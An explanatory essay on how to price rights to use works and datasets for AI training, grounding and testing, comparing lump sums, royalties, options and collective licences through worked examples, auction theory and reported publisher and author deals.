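# Lump Sums, Royalties and Options: Pricing Data Rights When Future Value Is Unknown and Very Unequal

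## What is being priced, and why a few contributions may matter most

A data right is permission to use a work or dataset to train, ground or test an AI system, on stated terms. AI companies buy these rights for news archives, books, songs, photographs, video and the written judgments of experts. Some sellers are contributors, the people who made the material. More often the seller is an intermediary, meaning a publisher, record label, online platform or data company that holds many contributors' rights and sells them together.

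Data rights are hard to price because buyer and seller agree on terms before either knows how much a given work will improve the AI system or how much money the improved system will earn. A small number of works may also account for most of the gain. Book publishers, record labels and sports teams have faced versions of this problem for much longer than AI companies, and the contracts now offered to contributors look a lot like theirs.

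### What the buyer gets

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting similar material. The effect remains even if the developer deletes its copy of a book, so a training licence is in practice permanent. Haynes (2025) treats it as permanent in *AI Licensing*, a pricing guide for the non-profit publisher CABI, and mentions a "crude, albeit common" industry convention that perpetual means 15 years.

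Grounding happens later, when a user asks a question. The system fetches relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The buyer needs access for as long as it wants to give current answers, so Haynes prices grounding for a term of one or three years. For a product already sold by subscription, he suggests a starting price equal to the ordinary annual price for one year of grounding, three times that price for three years, and fifteen times for training.

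Test data measures how well a system performs. Secrecy is much of what the buyer pays for, because a high score shows little once the test questions have appeared in the training data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists such leaks among the reasons data can lose value as it spreads, even though in principle any number of buyers can use the same data at once.

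Standards writers already separate some of these uses. RSL Standard's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 0.9 Specification*, a format for machine-readable licence terms on websites, has one label for training and another for feeding content into a model at answer time. A draft vocabulary from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, makes a similar distinction. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Courtney Radsch objects to pricing the two separately. She argues that retrieval is useless without a trained model and that developers trained their models on publishers' text without consent, so a fee for retrieval alone gives them the training for free. Her argument is strong for past use, but the distinction still matters for new rights because a developer can log each document a system fetches to answer a query, while a training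 run produces no such count.

Neither buyer nor seller can easily find out in advance what a dataset is worth. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox" in which a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and anyone who can examine it can copy it. A dataset's value also differs from buyer to buyer, because it adds less to a model whose developer already holds something similar.

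### Who gets paid, and how much of it is public

Radsch's Brookings commentary sorts the market into three tiers. In the top tier, AI companies sign confidential deals directly with large publishers. In the middle tier, more than a dozen intermediaries sell access on behalf of smaller publishers. Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, names TollBit, ProRata, Created by Humans and Cloudflare among them, and notes that some charge for access to content and others for its use. Local newspapers, specialist outlets and most individual creators are in the bottom tier and have no licence income.

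Intermediaries may not pass on the money they receive. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented, only seven pay the person who made the material. Experts who write new training material to order are better placed because companies such as Mercor, which connects AI developers with specialists, pay them by the hour.

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful public count of data deals. Of the 73 publicly reported deals it lists, 16 have a disclosed price, and these total $677.3 million. Six deals mention sharing revenue with contributors, but only one of those, an agreement by the publisher HarperCollins, has a public figure, which is $2,500 a book. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list that agreement at $5,000 a title, split evenly between author and publisher, which is a fixed fee rather than a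 continuing share of revenue.

The total is rough. Jia and colleagues took the bottom of any reported range, and they warn that their list leans towards large, English-language, American deals. Their sum also includes all of News Corp's $250 million from OpenAI, which covers five years, but only one year of Google's $60 million annual payments to Reddit. The News Corp deal makes up 37% of the total. Across the 15 deals, the median price is $25 million and the mean about $45 million. These prices are for whole catalogues, so they don't show how value is spread across the works in them.

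Newer counts are higher. Rob Kelly's June update to *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), in his newsletter Media and the Machine, listed 91 public content deals. Logue's *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) had more than 90 that month. By 24 September Kelly's list had reached 99, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Kelly also passes on a former Meta dealmaker's guess that 50 to 100 private deals exist for every public one. If that is anywhere near right, each of these lists covers only one or two percent of deals.

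It is less clear whether the market is still growing. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thinks the big agreements are slowing down, and cites a publishing executive who said that talks with AI companies have nearly stopped. But Kelly added eight deals between June and late September, close to the pace of 36 a year he had projected, and Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported another large deal on 30 November. Both accounts could be true if famous publishers keep signing deals while everyone else waits.

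The change in what buyers want is clearer. Kelly counted two deals with live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. He now estimates that training is central to roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals, whereas in 2024 the vast majority included it. This shift affects the form of payment, because the parties can count uses under live access. Pachal describes sellers moving from charging each time a bot copies a page to charging only when the page contributes to an answer. He cites AirOps research in which about 15 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved made it into its final answers, so the choice between these events greatly affects how many uses a seller can charge for.

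### Lump sums, royalties and options

A lump sum is a fixed payment that does not depend on what the right turns out to be worth. It is still a lump sum if the buyer pays it over several years. The magazine publisher People Inc. has such a contract with Meta, and Davies quotes one of the publisher's executives calling it an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

A royalty is a share of revenue or an amount per use. It depends on the outcome, so somebody has to measure the outcome. Buyers often pay part of it early, as an advance, and then withhold later royalties until they have recovered the advance, which is called recoupment. A threshold share is a royalty that starts only above an agreed amount, such as 10% of whatever a work earns beyond $10,000.

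An option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy, extend or reprice later on terms fixed now. Suppose a developer pays a photographer $50 today for the right to buy a permanent licence within two years at $5,000. If the photographs prove ordinary, the developer lets the option lapse and loses the $50. If they prove very useful, it pays the $5,000, which is far more than the photographer could have asked at the start but may still be far less than the photographs are worth. The contributor can also hold an option, as a right to renegotiate the price or withdraw the work.

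A collective licence covers many contributors' works at once. The collective bargains with the buyer and divides the money among contributors by a common rule. It can charge either a lump sum or a royalty.

### Heavy tails

How much the choice of contract matters depends on how unequal the outcomes are. Adult heights are not very unequal, and one more person in the room barely changes the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, by contrast, rare and very large values make up much of the total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which every work is worth at least some minimum *m*, and the chance that a work is worth more than *x* is

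P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Doubling *x* cuts the chance to a quarter if α is 2, but only to a half if α is 1.

The mean is finite only when α is above 1. When α is exactly 1, we can group the works into value brackets that double each time, starting with $100 to $200 and $200 to $400. Each bracket holds half as many works as the one below it, but each work is worth about twice as much, so every bracket adds the same amount to the average. There is no highest bracket, so the mean is infinite. When α is above 1, each bracket adds less than the one below it, and the mean is αm/(α − 1).

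The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is finite only when α is above 2, because doubling a value quadruples its square. When α is between 1 and 2, a mean exists, but the average of past results estimates it unreliably, since one new hit (a contribution worth many times the average) can change that average a lot.

The buyer's profits cap what a work can pay, so the average value is always finite, but it may depend heavily on the size of the cap. The table gives this average for each cap when the minimum value is $100.

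| Tail index | Average with a $1 million cap | Average with a $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $298 | $300 |
| 1 | $1,021 | $1,712 |
| 0.5 | $19,900 | $632,356 |

At an index of 1.5, raising the cap a thousandfold changes the average by less than 1%, so the two sides can agree on a price without agreeing on how big the buyer might become. At an index of 0.5, the same change multiplies the average by about 32, so a flat price depends mostly on the largest success the two sides think is possible.

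### A thousand works

A simpler example is enough to compare the contracts. A buyer wants the rights to 1,000 works by 1,000 contributors. To this buyer, 990 works are worth $100 each and the other ten are hits worth $100,000 each. Nobody knows which works are the hits. Contributors can bargain for half the value.

The ordinary works are worth $99,000 together and the ten hits $1,000,000, so the hits hold 91% of the value. The average work is worth $1,099, and a contributor who receives half of that can expect $549.50. This happens to be close to the $550 that Haynes gives as the middle price for training rights to an academic monograph, so the example is in a realistic range. If everyone knew in advance which works were hits, 990 contributors would get $50 each and ten would get $50,000 each.

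Testing a sample first does not solve the buyer's problem. Suppose the buyer could measure the value of 50 works perfectly before naming a price. The sample has about a 60% chance of containing no hits, in which case the buyer would estimate the average at $100. With exactly one hit, the estimate would be $2,098. No sample of 50 would give an estimate close to the true average of $1,099.

The example is simpler than reality because it assumes fixed values that add up, whereas the value of a real work depends on what else the developer holds.

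People who accept all these numbers can still disagree about the contract. Some would pay a lump sum, because $549.50 today is certain and is more than 99 contributors in 100 would ever receive from a half share. Others would pay a share of revenue, so that the people who made the hits are paid in proportion to what those hits earn. Others would pay in stages, with a modest price now and options to extend or reprice once the works have shown their value. A fourth group would have contributors license through a collective that charges for everything at once and divides the money by rule, as the Internet Licensing Collective has begun to do with Yahoo, its first licensee (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

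Part of the disagreement is over risk, since a large publisher can wait years for an uncertain royalty more easily than a freelance writer can. Much of the rest is over questions of fact. Can anyone measure what one work adds to a model well enough to base payment on it? Are real contributions as unequal as the ones in the example? When book and music publishers bought rights outright and a few works became hits, what did the creators end up with, and did the law give them any recourse? When investors back many young athletes and few succeed, who pays for the others? If a contract promises money later, does the buyer just reduce the first payment to make up for it?

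## The case for paying once

A lump sum insures contributors against the risk that their work earns little. In the example of the thousand works, a half share of revenue pays $50,000 to each of ten people and $50 to everyone else, and nobody knows in advance who the ten are. Someone without much money may reasonably prefer a smaller, guaranteed payment.

### What a sure payment is worth

Economists describe this preference with a utility function, which assigns a level of satisfaction to each level of wealth. A common choice is the logarithm of wealth. It implies that every 1% increase in wealth adds the same satisfaction, so an extra $1,000 adds almost ten times as much satisfaction for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $100,000.

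Take a contributor with $20,000 in savings who has a 1% chance of a $50,000 royalty and otherwise receives $50. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that this person would accept in place of the royalty. It is the value of *c* that solves

ln(20,000 + c) = 0.01 × ln(70,000) + 0.99 × ln(20,050)

The royalty is worth about $302 to the contributor, well below its average payout of $549.50. If the buyer offers a sure $400 instead, the contributor gains about $98 and the buyer saves an average of $149.50 per work. Any price between about $302 and $549.50 leaves both better off than the royalty would.

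The size of this gain depends on the contributor's wealth. The certainty equivalent is about $538 for a contributor with savings of $1 million, who therefore has little reason to buy the insurance, but only $117 for one with savings of $2,000. The people who most need a sure payment will therefore accept the lowest one, and a buyer who knows this can keep most of the gain.

The buyer takes on the risk that the contributor gives up, but it can spread that risk over many works. Suppose each work independently has a 1% chance of being a hit, so that the number of hits is no longer fixed at ten. The standard deviation of the value is about nine times the average for a single work, but only about 29% of the average total for 1,000 works. A buyer who pays $400 for each of 1,000 works loses money only if it gets three hits or fewer, which happens about 1% of the time. If it buys only 50 works at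 that price, it loses money about 60% of the time, because it usually gets no hits. So the insurance argument works for a large buyer and much less well for a start-up. Buying many works also reduces only the risk that differs from work to work. If the buyer's whole product fails, all the works lose their value together.

A lump sum also has practical advantages. It arrives early, and at an interest rate of 10%, $302 due in five years is worth about $188 today. Nobody has to track how the model uses each work, and the contributor does not have to trust the buyer's accounts. For ordinary works, tracking could easily cost more than it is worth. If it cost $50 to follow one work and pay its owner, that would equal the entire royalty for 990 of the 1,000 contributors.

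The ten people who made the hits would each receive $400 for a work worth $100,000. I don't think this is a decisive objection by itself, since people whose houses never burn down also lose money on fire insurance. But it is a serious one if the price was wrong from the start. The $400 offer makes sense only to people who know that one work in a hundred is a hit and that a hit is worth $100,000, and in the real market neither side knows these numbers.

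### Prices taken from past deals

The obvious substitute is the record of earlier deals. Suppose both sides look at 50 past works whose value is now clear. As with the buyer's test sample of 50, there is a 60.5% chance that none of them is a hit, and half the average value then appears to be $50. Both sides could in good faith consider $50 fair, although the royalty is worth about six times as much even to the cautious contributor with $20,000.

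About 31% of the time, the 50 works contain exactly one hit, and the half share then looks nearly twice as large as it should. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but it is usually far too low and sometimes far too high. The two sides would need about 300 past works for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit, and about 2,000 to reduce the standard error of the average to 20%.

Real records are less informative than this because they contain prices, not values. If buyers paid a flat price for every past work, the hits sold for the same price as everything else, and the next contributor could not learn what a hit was worth from even a thousand such deals. Haynes's rule of charging 15 times the annual subscription price for training has a related weakness, since a subscription price reflects what a work is worth to its readers rather than its value for training.

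### When the buyer can test the data and the contributor cannot

So far both sides have been equally ignorant. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) studies a market in which the buyer knows more. A dataset is of either high or low quality, and the buyer learns which by running small training experiments. The holder cannot afford such experiments and gets only a hint, which is right more than half the time but not always. Handing over the data costs the holder something, but even low-quality data is worth more to the buyer than that cost. The buyer then makes the holder a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

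In equilibrium the buyer offers a price equal to the holder's cost, whatever the quality of the data. If buyers paid more for good data, a buyer who discovered that a dataset was good could save money by making the low offer anyway, and the holder would accept it because it covers the cost. In the running example, if handing over a work costs the holder $20, the buyer pays $20 for every work, including hits, and keeps $1,079 per work on average.

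This result gives the buyer all the bargaining power. He and colleagues also consider a holder who sets a price first, based on the hint. Suppose the hint is right 90% of the time. Hits are so rare that, even after an encouraging hint, the chance that a work is a hit is only

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8.3%

A contributor who charges the full expected value would ask for $8,425 after an encouraging hint and $212 after a discouraging one. Both prices are above the $100 that an ordinary work is worth, so the buyer turns down all 990 of those and buys only the ten hits. On average, nine of the hits cost $8,425 each and one costs $212, so the buyer pays about $76,000 for works worth $1 million. He and colleagues call a good dataset with a pessimistic holder, like the $212 hit, a "hidden gem".

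A flat price of $400 helps ordinary contributors only if the buyer takes every work without knowing which are good. An informed buyer would rather pick the good ones, so ordinary contributors lose their insurance.

When a single holder charges the full expected value, the buyer's gain shrinks as the holder's hint about the data's value becomes more accurate, and disappears when the hint is perfect. He and colleagues therefore suggest certification or testing by a third party. When many holders compete for one exclusive licence, better hints make pricing mistakes rarer but make each remaining mistake a bigger bargain, so the buyer can sometimes gain overall. The buyer also gains from having more holders, because one of them is then more likely to have underpriced a good dataset.

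The assumption that buyers can measure quality perfectly is a strong one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's verification paradox assumes nearly the opposite, that a buyer cannot judge data it hasn't yet examined. How well a buyer can judge quality probably depends on the size of the dataset, since a developer can test a large archive from a sample more easily than it can test one novel. An outsider can't tell from a contract how much the buyer knew, because a buyer that knows nothing might offer one price for everything, and so might a buyer that has tested everything and wants to hide the results.

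He and colleagues' paper also gives a reason why a price can be fair today and much too low later. They measure a model's capability *z* as the share of tasks it can do, and assume that reaching *z* with data of quality *b* takes this much computing:

C = (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1

Under this formula, raising data quality from 1 to 2 saves 0.6 units of computing for a model that does half of all tasks, 6.8 units for one that does 90%, and 90 units for one that does 99%. The exact numbers depend on the formula, but the increase in savings matters to anyone selling a permanent right, because the buyer may reuse the data for much stronger models.

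### When one price is best for the seller

A single price can also favour the seller. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024, revised November 2026) examines a seller with no competitors whose buyers already have data of their own. Each buyer knows how good its own data is, but the seller does not. The paper examines when the seller should offer several versions of its dataset at different prices, as software companies do with basic and professional editions.

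The example is a classifier that blocks harmful responses from a chatbot. Some buyers' classifiers block too many safe responses, and others let too many harmful ones through, so the seller wants to sell each type of buyer a version that corrects its particular mistakes. If classifying everything correctly is worth 1, a seller facing three types of buyer would charge 0.10, 0.26 and 0.35 for three versions and earn 0.31 per buyer on average.

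But buyers can adjust their own models after the purchase. One of the cheaper versions corrects every harmful response that the buyer's classifier wrongly allows, but only 55% of the safe responses that it wrongly blocks. A buyer can purchase this version and then set its classifier to allow everything. The classifier then makes only the kind of mistake that this version fully corrects, so the buyer gets a perfect classifier at a reduced price. Once the seller accounts for this, its best option is to sell the full dataset to everyone at 0.30.

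Huang and colleagues prove that a single posted price for the full dataset is optimal more generally, as long as the number of buyers does not fall too steeply as their error rates rise. They extend the result to classifiers with more than two categories when buyers' data share a clean core and differ in how noise affects the labels.

This is good support for one price over a menu of versions, but it doesn't show that a lump sum beats a royalty. Huang and colleagues rule out royalties by assuming that the buyer pays before using the data and that the contract cannot depend on anything that happens afterwards. They also assume that supplying the data costs nothing and that the full dataset removes every error. But an author who expects the buyer's model to compete with her books does bear a cost, and no single book removes every error.

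He et al. and Huang et al. both arrive at a single price, but the money goes to different people. An informed buyer who sets the price offers only enough to cover the holder's cost, while a seller without rivals charges whatever price earns the most. A flat price may therefore be good for a large publisher with a unique archive and bad for a novelist who receives a standard offer.

### What flat deals have paid

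The best-known large agreement is News Corp's with OpenAI. Newsday reported that it covers new and archived articles, both for training and for answering users' questions. The companies did not disclose its length or value, but the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported $250 million over five years. That figure includes credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash (The Japan Times, 2024). Credits are worth less than cash to a publisher that wouldn't otherwise have bought the technology, so the figure probably overstates the value of what News Corp received. It is unclear whether any of the payment depends on use.

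Meta has become one of the most active buyers. In December 2025 it signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. Davies reports that Meta also has a multi-year agreement with Condé Nast, which the publisher's departing chief executive disclosed at an internal meeting. MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026) describes a deal that gives Meta archived and current material for training and for answering searches. The prices of the Condé Nast and Newsmax deals are not public.

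News Corp's three-year agreement with Meta is the exception. It is worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). "Up to" suggests that part of the money may be conditional, so the deal may not be a pure lump sum. People Inc.'s deal is the only one of these that a publisher has openly described as flat. Amazon, by contrast, pays the British newspaper group Reach according to how much it uses Reach's articles, Tobitt reports.

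For individual authors, the clearest example is HarperCollins's offer of $5,000 a title. The licence lasts three years, covers selected older nonfiction titles, and includes only books whose authors opt in, according to Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024). The buyer is reportedly Microsoft. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objects that an even split of the fee gives the publisher far too much, because standard contracts leave these rights with the author. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reported that the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, still found the total fairly attractive and stressed that HarperCollins had agreed to treat the deal as a one-off.

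The three-year term gives authors some protection because they can ask for a new price if the buyer wants to train on their books again, although earlier models keep what they have learned.

A lawsuit produced a much larger total, though less per book. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading books from pirate websites, and a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026 (AP, 2026). According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, and each title receives an equal amount. The first instalment is $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total, which implies a full payment of roughly $3,150. For most trade books, the author and publisher each get half by default.

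Payment has only just begun. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first round was scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026 and covers undisputed claims. Anthropic listed on the stock market in mid-November and must pay the remaining money into the fund within 30 days of listing, so the rest should follow soon. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported that two law firms have appealed against their exclusion from the lawyers' fees.

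The $3,150 payment compensates for past copying and is not the market price of a training licence. William Alsup, the judge who first handled the case, ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and he certified the class only for the piracy claims. The payment gives Anthropic no option on future books, and its size reflects the damages that Anthropic might have faced at trial. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, found that some authors consider it small next to the continuing threat from AI models.

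Equal payments avoid the need to measure what each book contributed, but the settlement still required a lot of work to find the books' owners and settle how they would divide the money. Administrators contacted authors and publishers, gave them months to file claims and then extended the period for resolving disagreements from 30 days to 60. A court-appointed official will decide any disagreements that remain. Owners of almost 42,000 eligible books never filed a claim.

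### Whether buyers could afford to pay everyone

These deals cover a small part of the text that developers use. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write all of it from scratch, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. To keep the estimate low, the paper assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At these rates a 70,000-word novel costs $150.

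Even so, writing the training data would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case studied. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The cost of writing the data exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers compared, and 100% for three.

The low wage and typing speed probably make the estimate too small as a measure of labour. The same method values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. The $150 for a novel is also far below the $5,000 that HarperCollins negotiated for a book.

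But the cost of writing a work again is a poor guide to what a developer should pay to license it. The writers have already finished these works, usually for other reasons, and can license them to several developers. Most web pages would also sell for much less than a book. A developer that had to pay for text would buy less of it and choose more carefully, so the total bill could be far lower than the estimate. Kandpal and Raffel similarly call for research on how to divide a fixed budget between data and computing.

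Their argument that only the richest companies could compensate everyone up front is harder to dismiss. They suggest royalties as an alternative, because royalties spread the cost over time and let contributors share in a large success. Buyers can also spread a lump sum over time, as Anthropic did by agreeing to fund its settlement in four instalments. But a developer still owes the instalments if its model earns nothing, whereas it would owe no revenue-based royalties.

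## The case for paying a share

A royalty suits a buyer without much cash because it is due only when a product earns money. In the example of the thousand works, a start-up that bought 50 works at $400 each would spend $20,000. Most of the time, it would get no hits and only $5,000 of value. If it had agreed to pay a half share instead, it would owe $2,500 in those cases.

The payment also rises if the data proves more valuable than anyone expected. If hits turn out to be worth $1 million instead of $100,000, a half share pays each of the ten people who made them $500,000, while everyone who took the lump sum still has $400. The two sides must agree on a percentage, but not on how big the buyer might become.

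A share can also give contributors a reason to maintain their data. A newspaper that earns money whenever an AI system uses its archive gains by correcting old articles and adding new ones, whereas a newspaper that sold the archive outright has already been paid. This incentive matters for data that needs updating, but hardly at all for a finished novel. It also depends on how contributors divide the money. If a thousand of them split one pool equally, a contributor whose corrections bring in an extra $1,000 gets $1 of it. To keep the incentive, someone must be able to measure what each contributor added.

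### Why sellers can earn more from shares

Economists also argue for paying a share because a developer usually knows more than a contributor about how much it could earn from a work. If the developer pays a lump sum, it keeps the benefit of that knowledge, but if it pays a share, the contributor gets part of the benefit.

Suppose two developers compete for a data right, and using it would cost either of them $100 in processing and computing. Buyer A could earn revenue of $0, $300 or $900, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of $360. Buyer B could earn the same amounts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of $270. The seller, who doesn't know these probabilities, holds an auction in which the higher bidder wins but pays on the terms of the losing bid. Each buyer's best bid is therefore the most it can pay without expecting a loss.

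If the bids are in cash, B can offer up to $170, so A wins and pays $170. If the bids are shares of revenue, B can offer up to 63%, because the other 37% of its $270 average revenue covers its $100 cost. A wins again and pays 63% of its own revenue, which is $227 on average. The seller can also ask for 100% of revenue above a threshold. B can accept a threshold of $200 because it has an even chance of earning at least that much, so it keeps $100 on average, enough to cover its cost. At the same threshold, A keeps $120 and pays $240 on average.

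| Form of bid | B's best bid | Seller's average receipt | A's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $170 | $170 | $90 |
| Share of revenue | 63% | $227 | $33 |
| Everything above a threshold | $200 | $240 | $20 |

A's average revenue is $90 higher than B's. In a cash auction, A keeps all of this difference. With a share, the seller gets 63% of it, or $57. With a threshold, the seller collects $700 if the buyer earns $900. A's chance of earning $900 is ten percentage points higher than B's, and that extra chance is worth $70 to the seller on average.

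Hansen (1985), in *Auctions with contingent payments*, was the first to show that a seller can earn more from shares than from cash. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Bidding with Securities*, extended the result to many other forms of payment. They call one form "steeper" than another if, at the point where a bidder would expect to pay the same under both, the expected payment under the first rises faster as the bidder's prospects improve. Cash is the flattest form, and the threshold contract, which they call a call option, is the steepest. They prove that steeper bids earn the seller more, whatever the bidders' private estimates.

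The form of payment can make a large difference to the seller's revenue. In one of their examples, two bidders each expect a profit between 20 and 110. The seller receives an average of 50 in cash, about 59 from a share and about 74.5 from a threshold contract, and no auction could raise more than 80. *Endogenous Entry To Security-Bid Auctions* (2016) adds that when entering the auction costs money, steeper bids also attract more bidders, which raises the seller's revenue further.

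For all this to work, the seller must announce that only one kind of bid counts and then keep to that rule. In an ordinary negotiation the seller will consider any offer, and DeMarzo and colleagues show that buyers then offer cash, which pays the seller least. A buyer with good prospects, like A, knows that a share of its revenue is worth more than the seller would guess, so it does better to offer a cash sum that looks equally attractive to the seller. This could be one reason so many early AI deals were for flat fees, although publishers also had reasons to want guaranteed money.

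### When a share earns less

The example assumes that A earns the same revenue whatever it has agreed to pay. But suppose A could spend another $40 on testing, which would raise its revenue from $0 to $900 in one case out of ten and so add $90 to its average revenue. After a cash purchase, A would spend the $40. If it owed 63% of its revenue, it would keep only $33 of the $90, and with the threshold only $20, so it would not do the testing under either arrangement.

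Oil companies have faced the same choice. DeMarzo and colleagues mention several American auctions in which the winners had promised such high royalties that they left the fields undeveloped, and the government received almost nothing. *Bidding and Drilling under Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ordin and Roberts, 2022), a study of oil leases in the Permian Basin, found that hidden effort changes which auction design earns the seller most. Hidden effort also rules out a more extreme idea from the economist Jacques Crémer, in which the seller refunds the buyer's $100 and takes all the revenue. In theory this would earn the seller $260 from A, but A would have no reason to do the work well.

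Shares can also pick the wrong buyer. Che and Kim's comment on DeMarzo and colleagues' *Bidding with Securities* drops the assumption that every bidder has the same costs. Suppose A would train a larger model, so that using the right costs it $180. A still expects a higher profit than B, $180 against $170, and still wins a cash auction at $170. But A can now offer only half its revenue, while B can offer 63%. B wins the share auction and pays A's 50% on an average revenue of $270, so the seller gets $135. With thresholds, A needs to keep the first $300 and B only the first $200. B wins and keeps the first $300, which leaves the seller only $120 on average.

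The ranking is now reversed. Che and Kim prove that this happens whenever the cost of using the asset rises faster than the profit as bidders get stronger. AI may well fit that pattern, since the developers that can do the most with a dataset often spend the most on computing.

Letting buyers choose their own mix of cash and royalty does not fix the problem. *Multidimensional Auctions of Contracts* (Kong, Perrigne and Vuong, 2022) studies 568 auctions of Louisiana oil leases between 1974 and 2003, in which each company offered both a cash payment and a royalty rate. A company that expects little oil, or may never drill, can promise a high royalty at little expected cost. The paper estimates that the state would have earned more by fixing the royalty rate and taking bids in cash alone.

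In one of their cases, a company bid $820 an acre and a 25% royalty. It would have bid $940 an acre if the royalty had been fixed at 23%. The higher rate lowered the bid by $120 an acre but raised the state's expected royalties by only $60, so the state lost $60 an acre overall. A contributor, or an intermediary selling on a contributor's behalf, would do better to name the percentage and let buyers compete over the advance.

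The ranking also assumes a seller who cares only about the average payment. If the amounts in the example are multiplied by 100, the seller can choose $17,000 in cash, a share that pays $22,700 on average or a threshold contract that pays $24,000 on average. The share and the threshold contract each pay nothing 40% of the time. For a contributor with $20,000 in savings and the logarithmic preferences described earlier, the share has a certainty equivalent of about $16,500 and the threshold contract about $15,500, both less than the cash. For a seller with $1 million, the share is worth about $22,400, so a wealthy publisher and a freelance writer could reasonably want different contracts for identical works.

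Real sellers may be more willing to take risks than this formula implies. In a laboratory experiment by Haber and Werfel, summarised on the legal blog Written Description, inventors were much less likely to accept a lump sum for a hypothetical patent if they could instead choose a payment that depended on results.

### A royalty model for training data

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to training data. Their main pricing model sets flat prices based on how much each dataset improves the buyer's model. An appendix adds a royalty version for buyers who are unsure how their model will turn out or lack the cash to pay in full.

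In the royalty version each seller sets a rate, and a rule combines the rates into one total percentage of the buyer's gain. When a new dataset arrives, the buyer takes it only if it will keep more money with the dataset than without it. If the gain rises from *u* to *u′* and the old total rate was *f*, the highest new total rate that the buyer will accept is

f′ = 1 − (1 − f) × u / u′

Suppose a developer gains $1,000 from the data it already licenses and pays the sellers 20% of this, so it keeps $800. A new dataset would raise the gain to $1,100. The formula gives a new total rate of 27.3%, at which the developer still keeps $800. If the rates add up, the new seller can ask for 7.3% of $1,100, or $80, although its data added $100. The other $20 goes to the earlier sellers, whose 20% now applies to a larger sum.

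Buyers in the model also have a maximum total rate. If this developer's maximum were 25%, the new seller could get only 5%, or $55. Late sellers therefore do worse than early ones, even when their data is equally good.

The model requires a fair and transparent rule for dividing the money among datasets but does not supply one. It also assumes that both sides can see estimates of what each dataset adds. Although Zhang and colleagues recommend the royalty to buyers who face uncertainty, their formulas treat the gain as a known number, so they can't show how much risk the royalty removes.

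Their market simulations cover only flat prices. In them, sellers who receive less than the full price gradually leave, and buyers who saved money at first end up with nothing to buy. This result follows closely from the assumption that a seller who gets half the full price has only a 50% chance of staying for the next round. That assumption is more plausible for people who write new training material every week than for the owner of a finished archive.

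### AI deals with a variable part

Music has the clearest rate among public AI licences. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, proposed a licence in 2024 under which generative AI services would pay 30% of their net income, subject to a minimum. STIM, its Swedish counterpart, introduced a licence in 2025 that combines a share of revenue with upfront payments.

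News publishers disclose much less. Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI in December 2023. TBS News' *Global news publisher partners with OpenAI in landmark deal allowing news access* describes a one-off payment for the archive, which OpenAI uses for training, and a larger annual fee for access to current articles. According to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement* (2023), especially popular articles could earn extra money.

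Only that last part is clearly a royalty, because an annual fee can be flat. Nobody has published the rate for popular articles or how OpenAI measures popularity. The total is also uncertain. TBS News and The Decoder, which both rely on the Financial Times, put it in the tens of millions of euros a year. Cullen and Davalos, in *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions*, give a similar sum for the three-year deal without making clear whether it is annual.

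Deals that combine fixed and variable payments seem to be common. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* reports that most of the 44 deals it draws on contain both. An executive at TIME said of the magazine's income from AI licences that "a lot of it is variable". OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith, now called People Inc., at least $16 million a year. A guaranteed minimum works much like an advance, since it protects the publisher if use is low and lets it earn more if use is high.

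Jia and colleagues found few deals that share revenue with contributors. This is consistent with AI companies making usage payments to publishers, because a publisher can receive those payments and still pay its writers nothing extra.

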